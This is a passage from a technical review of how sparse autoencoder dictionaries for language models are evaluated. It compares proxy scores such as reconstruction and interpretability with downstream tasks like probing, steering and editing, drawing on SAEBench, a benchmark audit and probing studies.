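- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide what activates each latent stay random, while the activation thresholds and the directions learn.
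- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely and the directions may move, but each must stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start.

They trained these on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per dictionary, and on Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they measured sparse probing and a form of editing. The editing test ran the model on a word such as "Paris" and replaced the values of some latents with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

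For BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three training runs were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

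Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the random versions match full training, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single random version matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder also has a small advantage in this table because its random directions follow the overall spread of the real activations. With directions drawn uniformly at random, its explained variance falls to 0.43.

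Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder kept almost nine tenths of the fully trained dictionary's lead over guessing. The researchers attribute this to the test picking the best latent out of tens of thousands, some of which will match any given concept by luck. The salmon's brain regions seemed to respond to emotions for much the same reason.

The strictly frozen versions did much worse on editing than they appear to from the raw scores. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the intended change and 1 for preservation, which averages to 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the fully trained dictionary's 0.72. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained dictionaries. Editing barely worked there for any version, so the similar scores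 are not evidence that random parts are as good as learned ones.

The researchers compared full training with restricted versions of two designs at three places in the two models. Full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons. On one-latent probing and editing, it was significantly better than the strictly frozen versions in 39 of 48 comparisons, but significantly better than the soft-frozen version in only 2 of 12. Two of the strictly frozen setups explained none of the variance, which makes full training look slightly better than it should. But three training runs per version are too few to conclude from a non-significant difference that two versions perform equally well.

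The controls also differ in which training they remove. Interpretability scores and sparse probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have a trained encoder, so good results on these two measures do not show that learning is unnecessary. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88, close to the 0.90 of full training.

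### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the 0.8 cosine constraint leaves no room for meaningful features. They calculate that the chance of any latent starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given true feature is below one in $10^{315}$. In their view, any success the soft-frozen dictionary has must come from combining nearly random directions efficiently.

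But a direction can stay within that limit and still learn a good deal. Let $s$ be the random start and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Then the direction

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

also has length 1, and its cosine with $s$ is exactly 0.8. Its cosine with $u$ is 0.6. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature in the model. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this is about 30 times as much alignment as chance would give. The tiny probability is correct for an alignment of 0.8, but a latent may be useful with less.

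Tighter limits shrink the learned part but do not remove it. At a limit of 0.9 it can still reach 0.44, and at 0.95 it can reach 0.31. Korznikov and colleagues tried both, and their results can be set beside those for directions that started in the same way but never moved:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
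| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (strictly frozen) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The researchers emphasise that probing and editing scores fall only slightly as the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.95. But in the last row, preventing the directions from moving at all reduced both explained variance and the editing score by more than all the earlier restrictions combined. Small learned changes to the directions evidently matter a great deal for both. Probing hardly depends on them, as expected of a measure that uses only the latents' activity.

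Korznikov and colleagues noticed that most directions are still close to their random start early in training, even though explained variance has already reached 0.80, against a final 0.86. They suspect that most of a dictionary's performance comes from such small adjustments, but do not claim to have confirmed it. If they are right, closeness to a random start is weak evidence that a direction is meaningless, because the small change may be what carries the feature.

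## Correlations between scores and usefulness across many dictionaries

The most direct way to check a proxy score is to train many dictionaries on the same language model, score them all, and see whether those with better scores are more useful. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench for such comparisons, and two later studies draw on it. One measures the correlation between interpretability and steering success. The other checks SAEBench's own measures, because a good proxy will look bad if tested against a poor measure of usefulness.

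### The SAEBench dictionaries and tests

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, five of which were described earlier. The other two are Gated dictionaries, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and P-anneal dictionaries, whose sparsity penalty gradually becomes more like a count of active latents during training. They trained each design at three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. Half the dictionaries were for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and half for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so two dictionaries can differ in only one respect, like the two arms of a trial.

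SAEBench has eight measures. Loss recovered and automated interpretability are proxy scores, while sparse probing and unlearning are downstream tasks. The fifth measures absorption, and the sixth is the editing test with Paris and Tokyo. The remaining two delete latents and measure the effect on a classifier.

One of these is spurious correlation removal (SCR). Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier partly learns to detect gender. They then find the latents most closely tied to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

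$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. With invented accuracies of 60, 75 and 90 percent, the score is 0.5. A dictionary does well if a few latents contain everything about gender and nothing about profession.

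Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several professions. Researchers delete the latents tied to one profession and measure how much more this damages that profession's classifier than the others.

### Where reconstruction misranks the designs

Among the largest dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven, but it was best or nearly best on absorption, editing, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at an L0 of 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs like Matryoshka led by 30 to 40 percent on SCR and absorption. P-anneal also had consistently less absorption than Gated, although it recovered less of the loss.

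Karvonen and colleagues conclude from results like these that gains on proxy scores "do not reliably translate to better practical performance". The word "reliably" matters because reconstruction did identify the worst design. ReLU dictionaries recovered the least loss and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, editing and TPP. However, the largest ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 were the best of all at probing with a single latent.

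Better reconstruction seems to have done little to make TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries more useful. Karvonen and colleagues say on their project page that these designs are often hard to tell apart on SAEBench, although the work behind them had focused mainly on reconstruction. This resembles a drug that improves a marker without making patients noticeably better or worse.

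The case against reconstruction therefore depends heavily on Matryoshka, whose advantage often disappears at an L0 above 200. Its lead on SCR also did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly. That is plausible, but it means the clearest results come from one language model.

Details of training can also reverse a comparison between designs. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU dictionaries had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training of ReLU dictionaries, these had the most absorption. They now believe they got the earlier result because many of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active.

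### The best L0 depends on the task

L0 is a poor surrogate because lower values help with some tasks and hurt with others. Dictionaries with a lower L0 tend to have higher interpretability scores, but a higher L0 improves reconstruction, editing and TPP, and reduces absorption. Editing and TPP were best at values above 400, well outside the usual range. SCR was generally best between 20 and 200, and sparse probing also tended to be best at moderate values.

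SCR and TPP rank dictionaries differently, even though both are computed by deleting latents and checking classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues call this disagreement confusing. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise researchers to test any new design at several values of L0. Otherwise, a design may appear better at a task only because its dictionaries were more or less sparse.

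### Larger dictionaries

The most striking result concerns size. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, averaging over those with an L0 between 40 and 200:

| Measure | Effect of more latents in most designs | Effect in Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
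| SCR | Worse | Generally better |

Of all the SAEBench results, the effect of dictionary size comes closest to a surrogate that improves while the outcome worsens. Making a dictionary larger improves two proxy scores but, in most designs, makes it worse at keeping concepts separate. The design, data and language model stay the same, so they can't explain the result. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries. Across sizes from 16,000 to a million latents in two Gemma models, larger dictionaries had better loss recovered and interpretability but worse absorption, SCR and TPP.

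Feature splitting could explain both effects. Several narrow latents for gender may be easier to describe than a single broad one, and the extra directions allow a better reconstruction. But deleting 20 latents then removes less of the model's information about gender. Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to keep broad latents alongside narrow ones, which would explain why they mostly avoid the problem.

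The SCR result may arise because twenty latents are a smaller share of a large dictionary than of a small one, so the test intervenes less. Karvonen and colleagues therefore varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500. SCR still got worse with dictionary size in most designs, but it improved for ReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries. In the earlier version of the benchmark, smaller TopK dictionaries were clearly better when researchers could delete only ten latents. With up to 500 deletions, larger dictionaries had no clear advantage.

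A more serious limitation is that neither absorption nor SCR is a downstream task. Researchers measure them because they expect dictionaries that separate concepts well to be more useful. A doctor who knew only that torcetrapib raised both HDL cholesterol and blood pressure would have had good reason to worry but would not have known whether the drug killed people. The SAEBench result on size is similar, because two scores improve while two warning signs get worse. On sparse probing itself, the December results showed larger dictionaries doing worse in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, with no consistent pattern in later layers.

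### Interpretability and steering in 90 dictionaries

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares a proxy score with performance on a downstream task. The study uses 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated) and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. It does not include Matryoshka dictionaries.

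For each dictionary, they calculated SAEBench's interpretability score on 1,000 latents and tested steering on 100 of these, chosen at random. They steered the model with one latent at a time while it answered ordinary instructions, using five instructions to choose among six strengths and another five to measure the result. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

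$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, so fluent text that ignores the concept scores zero. The three language models averaged between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so at most about one answer in six had no zeros.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well the dictionaries' interpretability scores agreed with their steering scores. Tau is the share of dictionary pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ties aside, the two scores ranked about 65 percent of the 4,005 pairs in the same order, so someone who always picked the more interpretable of two dictionaries would get the better one for steering about two times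 in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

To control for language model, design and sparsity, the researchers repeated the calculation within groups of dictionaries that shared one of these factors, and averaged the results:

| Factor held fixed | Average tau | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| Design | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| L0 | 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.36 |

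The average of the three is 0.25. The grouping is only a partial control, because each group holds one factor fixed and lets the other two vary. For instance, a group with the same L0 mixes five designs and three language models.

The figure for equal L0 is the most relevant to choosing between designs, since researchers usually compare designs at the same sparsity. It depends strongly on that sparsity. Tau was 0.54 at an L0 of 50, which means that the two scores rank 77 percent of pairs in the same order. It was 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at both 160 and 320, then turned negative at 520 and 820. The interpretability score may therefore be more informative in the range most people use than the overall figure would suggest. But each of these figures comes from only 15 dictionaries, and only the one at 50 is clearly different from zero.

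All of these correlations compare averages for whole dictionaries, so they do not measure the individual-level association.

### After selecting latents by their effect on output

Most latents are poor at steering, so *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* also proposes a way to find the good ones. The researchers amplify one latent and measure how the model's confidence about the next token changes. If $p$ is the list of probabilities for the next token, they define

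$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

as the average of the negative log probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens. They then favour latents that change $C_k$ the most in either direction. On this measure, a latent that barely affects the model's predictions is a bad candidate, however clear its description.

Selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. An earlier method based on the latent's effect on output reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for the same three models. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several subsets of the top-ranked latents and kept the best one for each dictionary.

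They then compared each dictionary's interpretability score with its percentage gain from selection. Tau was −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07, so they detected no relationship. They concluded that for the most effective latents "interpretability is at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental".

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a percentage gain is a change and a steering score is a level. Consider two invented dictionaries:

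| | Interpretability | Steering before selection | Steering after selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Dictionary B | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |

Dictionary A is more interpretable and better for steering both before and after selection, yet dictionary B has the larger percentage gain. If interpretable dictionaries tend to start with higher steering scores, they will tend to have smaller percentage gains, because the formula divides by the starting score. To support their conclusion, the researchers would need to correlate interpretability with the steering score after selection, preferably using the interpretability of the selected latents.

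The main result, a tau of 0.30, relates levels across dictionaries that mostly differ in several ways at once, whereas a trial-level association relates changes to changes. Of the 4,005 pairs, only 495 differ in a single factor, and 90 of those differ in the language model, which isn't a training change. The remaining 405 pairs, about a tenth of the total, are the most like clinical trials. The SAEBench result on size compares changes with changes, but for only one kind of change.

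### Testing the measures of usefulness

When a proxy score disagrees with a measure of usefulness, either one may be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit by David Chanin, examines six of SAEBench's evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It does not cover absorption or unlearning.

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the runs is therefore noise. These are some of the results:

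| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

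The last column shows how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be before a researcher with one run of each can conclude that the dictionaries differ. This gap is 3.93 times the standard deviation. The multiple is large because both scores contain noise and five runs give only a rough estimate of that noise. For TPP with 50 deletions, the gap must be nearly as large as the score. The interpretability score varies little here because it averages over 1,000 latents.

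Chanin next followed four dictionaries through training, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. As training went on, TPP rose when the test deleted ten latents or fewer and fell in all four dictionaries when the test deleted 50 or more. With ten deletions, SCR fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. Chanin regards these declines as a clear sign of a bad measure, since training should make a dictionary better.

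That assumption is questionable. Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption increases with training time, so longer training may make a dictionary worse at keeping concepts separate, and a falling score could correctly reflect that.

Tests on synthetic data avoid this ambiguity. Chanin checked whether each measure ranked the audit's 35 SynthSAEBench dictionaries by how closely their directions matched the true features. The rank correlations depended on how many latents the test used or deleted:

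| Measure | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, though it distinguishes poorly between good dictionaries. With 16 latents, almost every dictionary detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP tracked quality better on features the dictionaries were too small to represent than on features they should have learned, which suggests it measures something other than quality.

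SCR has the worst problem, because better dictionaries tend to get lower scores when the test deletes 500 latents. Even with ten deletions, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin also reports that the correlation for ten deletions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the frequency or strength of the synthetic features. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since each comes from only five trained dictionaries and one random seed.

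Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This removes part of the case against the proxy scores, because a disagreement between reconstruction and SCR may come from a flaw in SCR. Karvonen and colleagues based their main SCR results on 20 deletions, where SCR still correlated positively with the true features in Chanin's tests, so those results are some evidence but not strong evidence by themselves. Matryoshka still has an advantage on absorption, editing and sparse probing. The finding that larger dictionaries get worse now depends mainly on absorption, which Chanin did not examine.

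The audit also provides new evidence against using the interpretability score as a proxy. Chanin shuffled the directions in a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but was paired with the wrong direction. The dictionary's interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and its sparse probing score was essentially unchanged. Its editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and its SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. The shuffled dictionary would be useless for steering, but nobody could tell from its interpretability score. Reconstruction error would expose this particular damage immediately, so the example supports using several scores together.

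### Similar dictionaries and the effect of noise

Researchers more often need a benchmark to tell whether a small change to the training helped than to tell a terrible dictionary from a good one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests benchmarks on this task with four variants of the Matryoshka design that differ only in how many nested sizes each training step uses. Chanin trained each variant three times from different random starts.

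Only seven of 34 scores showed clear differences between the variants. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are ever active, two come from the newer probing test, and one is the editing score. For nine of the 34, the best variant was different in each of the three random starts. This would happen 38 percent of the time if the best variant were picked at random, so these nine scores gave no evidence that any variant was better than the others.

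Chanin also checked whether the measures agreed with one another. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 among the very different dictionaries in the training experiment, but only 0.08 among the similar Matryoshka variants. Both numbers are rough because each set had only four dictionaries, but one would expect such a drop if the measures were noisy.

Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way. Suppose each measured score is the sum of a true value and a random error. The errors do not make the two scores rise and fall together, but they do make each score vary more, and a correlation divides the first quantity by the second. Define a score's reliability as the share of its variance that comes from real differences. Then

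$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If the true correlation between a proxy and a task is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.36, which makes a moderately good proxy look like a poor one.

Reliability depends on which dictionaries researchers compare, as well as on the test. When Chanin repeated the SCR test with ten deletions on one dictionary, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.008. If the true scores of a varied set of dictionaries have a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability is about 0.98, but if the dictionaries are similar and that standard deviation is 0.005, the reliability is only 0.28. Differences between training runs reduce reliability further. Among the Matryoshka variants, the choice of variant accounted for 39 percent of the variance in explained-variance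 scores and 9 percent of the variance in SCR. If these shares are treated as rough reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two measures would produce an observed correlation of about 0.11.

The same correction could make the link between interpretability and steering look much stronger. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.30 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.45. If the interpretability and steering scores had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the true correlation would be about 0.75, in the range that IQWiG calls unclear. These reliabilities are illustrative, but a steering score based on 100 latents, few of which steer well, is likely to be noisy.

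Errors that the two scores share would strengthen the correlation between them. If the steering judge looks for the concept named in a latent's description, a wrong description lowers both the interpretability score and the steering score, even when the latent has a clear and consistent effect on the output. Some of the correlation would then reflect the quality of the descriptions rather than that of the dictionaries. Random noise only pulls correlations towards zero, so it cannot explain a strong correlation in the wrong direction, such as the −0.64 between SCR and the true features.

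## Probing compared with simpler methods

SAEBench compares dictionaries with one another, but researchers have also compared them with simpler methods for the same tasks. If a dictionary with good proxy scores does worse than a simpler method, good scores do not guarantee usefulness, though they may still rank dictionaries correctly. Similarly, a new blood pressure drug can prevent fewer strokes than an old one even if blood pressure is a good surrogate for strokes.

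### Results on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. One task is to determine whether a named athlete plays basketball, and another is to determine whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token in one layer. The tasks later became the basis of the newer SAEBench probing test, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rates as the most reliable measure in its audit.

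The researchers built the dictionary probes from Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. For each task, they averaged each latent's value separately over the positive and negative training examples, and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose two averages differed most. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, on those latents alone. The competing methods used the raw activation and included logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

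The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

With several dictionary probes and 113 tasks, some probes will win by luck, so picking the winners from the test results would be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues instead picked the method that did best on separate validation data, then measured how well it did on the test data. They did this first without dictionary probes among the options and then with them.

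When training data were plentiful and balanced, this procedure picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected no gain here. They thought dictionaries would help when a good classifier is hard to learn, because a few meaningful latents should be a better starting point than thousands of raw numbers.

The researchers therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels. Dictionary probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the dictionary. This rule would have helped dictionary probes if they had been better with little data. Dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B did not help under these conditions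 either.

On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, the dictionary probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one, the goal was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

That latent's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", doesn't reveal the problem, and a judge testing the description on mostly English passages would probably give it a high interpretability score. Another latent detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so its score would probably understate its usefulness. Two examples are too few to measure the individual-level association, but they show that it can fail in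 both directions.

### Size, sparsity and design

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared dictionaries with each other and found that, at a given size, those with a higher L0 made better probes. Using sparsity as the proxy score would therefore have favored the worse dictionary, while using reconstruction error, which falls as L0 rises, would have favored the better one. This fits the experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which probing also worked best at a fairly high L0.

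Dictionary size made almost no difference to probing, and larger dictionaries were if anything very slightly worse. Since larger Gemma Scope dictionaries did better on loss recovered and interpretability in SAEBench, increasing dictionary size seems to improve two proxy scores without improving probing. This evidence is more direct than the earlier results on absorption and SCR, because probing is a downstream task. However, limiting a probe to a few latents puts large dictionaries at a disadvantage if they split a concept into many narrow latents.

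The researchers then tested eight designs from SAEBench, counting two versions of ReLU separately. They plotted each design's best average AUC across its L0 values against its release date. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels conclude in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for downstream tasks, because newer designs had improved it without clearly improving probing.

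This is weak evidence against reconstruction as a proxy. With only eight designs, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss a moderate one. Release date is also a poor substitute for reconstruction quality. Matryoshka, the newest design, recovered less of the loss in SAEBench than several older ones. A better test would compare each design's AUC with its own reconstruction error at the same L0.

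### Why earlier advantages disappeared

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2024 that dictionary probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues note that this result came from a single dataset, which may be one of the few where dictionary probes do better. They also consider the comparison too weak.

The Anthropic team had used every token of a text instead of only the last, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. For the comparison, they took each neuron's highest value in the same way. This works poorly because a single neuron seldom has a meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger competitor that learns which tokens matter. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its output is

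$$\sum_t a_t \, (x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The learned direction $q$ determines how much weight $a_t$ each token receives, and the learned direction $v$ reads the concept from it.

In this experiment, dictionary probes that used only the last token beat the simpler methods on 2.2 percent of the datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 percent when only the dictionary probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7 percent when the simpler methods could too. These percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, so the changes depend on only a few datasets. However, the paper gives the sample as 60 datasets.

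Dictionary probes also lost their apparent advantage on some very noisy datasets when the researchers stopped using test results to choose the best method. Dictionaries had seemed unusually good at exposing flaws in datasets, but a simpler method could expose them too. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. The researchers also found such sentences by training a logistic regression on the faulty labels and examining the most confident predictions that contradicted them.

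Dictionaries kept a practical advantage in this work because Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many latents, which makes suspicious patterns easier to spot. Kantamneni and Engels also think their simpler method might miss a flaw that is only the second or third most important pattern in a dataset. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

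### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether probes could detect when a user was asking the chat version of Gemma-2-9B for help with something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Some of the harmless prompts contained dangerous text but only asked for something innocent, such as a count of its words.

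The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks and innocent requests not seen in training. They expected an ordinary linear probe to do better on familiar prompts, but thought a dictionary probe might do better on unfamiliar ones because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

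The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

To see whether the dictionary had lost relevant information, the team trained linear probes on its rebuilt activations. The AUC fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by only 0.002 on familiar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed nearly all of the damage. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the rebuilt activations would misrank about one pair in 20, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for a probe on the originals.

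The original dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed about half of the gap between the dictionaries and the linear probe. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked about as well.

The chat training also allows a direct comparison between a proxy score and a downstream task. In some runs, the team reset some of the latents to random values before the extra training. This could lower the interpretability score below that of the original dictionary, but probing still improved, so someone choosing by interpretability would have rejected the dictionary that worked better for probing. The team suspects that the reset latents lowered the score because they had too little training, and warns that the score depended heavily on the text used to measure it. The comparison also covers only one training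 change and one task.

For this score, the team gave more weight to latents that are active more often. Suppose 15,000 latents for rare word pairs score 0.95 and 1,000 uninterpretable latents score 0.5. The plain average is 0.92. If the uninterpretable latents account for 90 percent of all activity, the weighted average is 0.55. The usual plain average can therefore make a dictionary look interpretable when most of its activity comes from uninterpretable latents.

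The dictionary did help the researchers clean their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training either kind of probe, so the linear probe also benefited from the dictionary.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on dictionaries a lower priority because of these results and similar failures that other groups had found in probing, steering and unlearning. They say these results alone would not have changed their plans. They did not abandon dictionaries as a tool, and they recommend that future work focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on what limits dictionaries on real tasks.

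### Whether a perfect dictionary would win

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, point out that a dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier with enough training data should do better with the original. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect dictionary would beat linear probes. "Harmful intent" might combine many of the model's own concepts, in which case no small set of latents could capture it, while a linear probe can use every direction at once.

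The choice of layer could also favour the simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where these methods did best on average. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that the model may not represent some of the 113 concepts directly in that layer. A perfect dictionary would then have no latent for them, while a simpler method could still combine many weakly related directions. Someone who replied accepted the point but expected it to make little difference.

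A classifier with less information can sometimes do as well or better, because a linear probe can only use information that lies along a direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that when a model has more features than dimensions, a simple rule about the features can become a curved boundary in the activations.

Suppose a model represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with only one active at a time, and a concept applies whenever the active feature's strength is above 1. A perfect dictionary outputs the three strengths, so a linear probe can detect the concept by checking whether their sum is above 1. In the plane, the positive examples lie further out along all three directions and surround the negative ones, so no straight line can separate them. A linear probe would therefore do better on the perfect dictionary's outputs than on the model's activations.

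Whether a perfect dictionary would beat a linear probe depends on the concept. For harmful intent, it could at best have tied, since the probe was already almost perfect. Losing these tests is strong evidence against using current dictionaries as classifiers, but weaker evidence that they don't capture the model's own concepts.

### Concepts that nobody has specified

Peng and colleagues argue that critics have tested dictionaries on the wrong kind of task. In probing, steering and unlearning, researchers start with a concept and use the dictionary to act on it. Labelled examples or a plain instruction to the model can often do that better. In AxBench, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, detected concepts more accurately than a dictionary did. In *SwordBench* (2026), which used images, classifiers based on dictionaries consistently did worse than linear probes.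 Peng and colleagues believe that dictionaries are valuable when researchers are trying to discover concepts.

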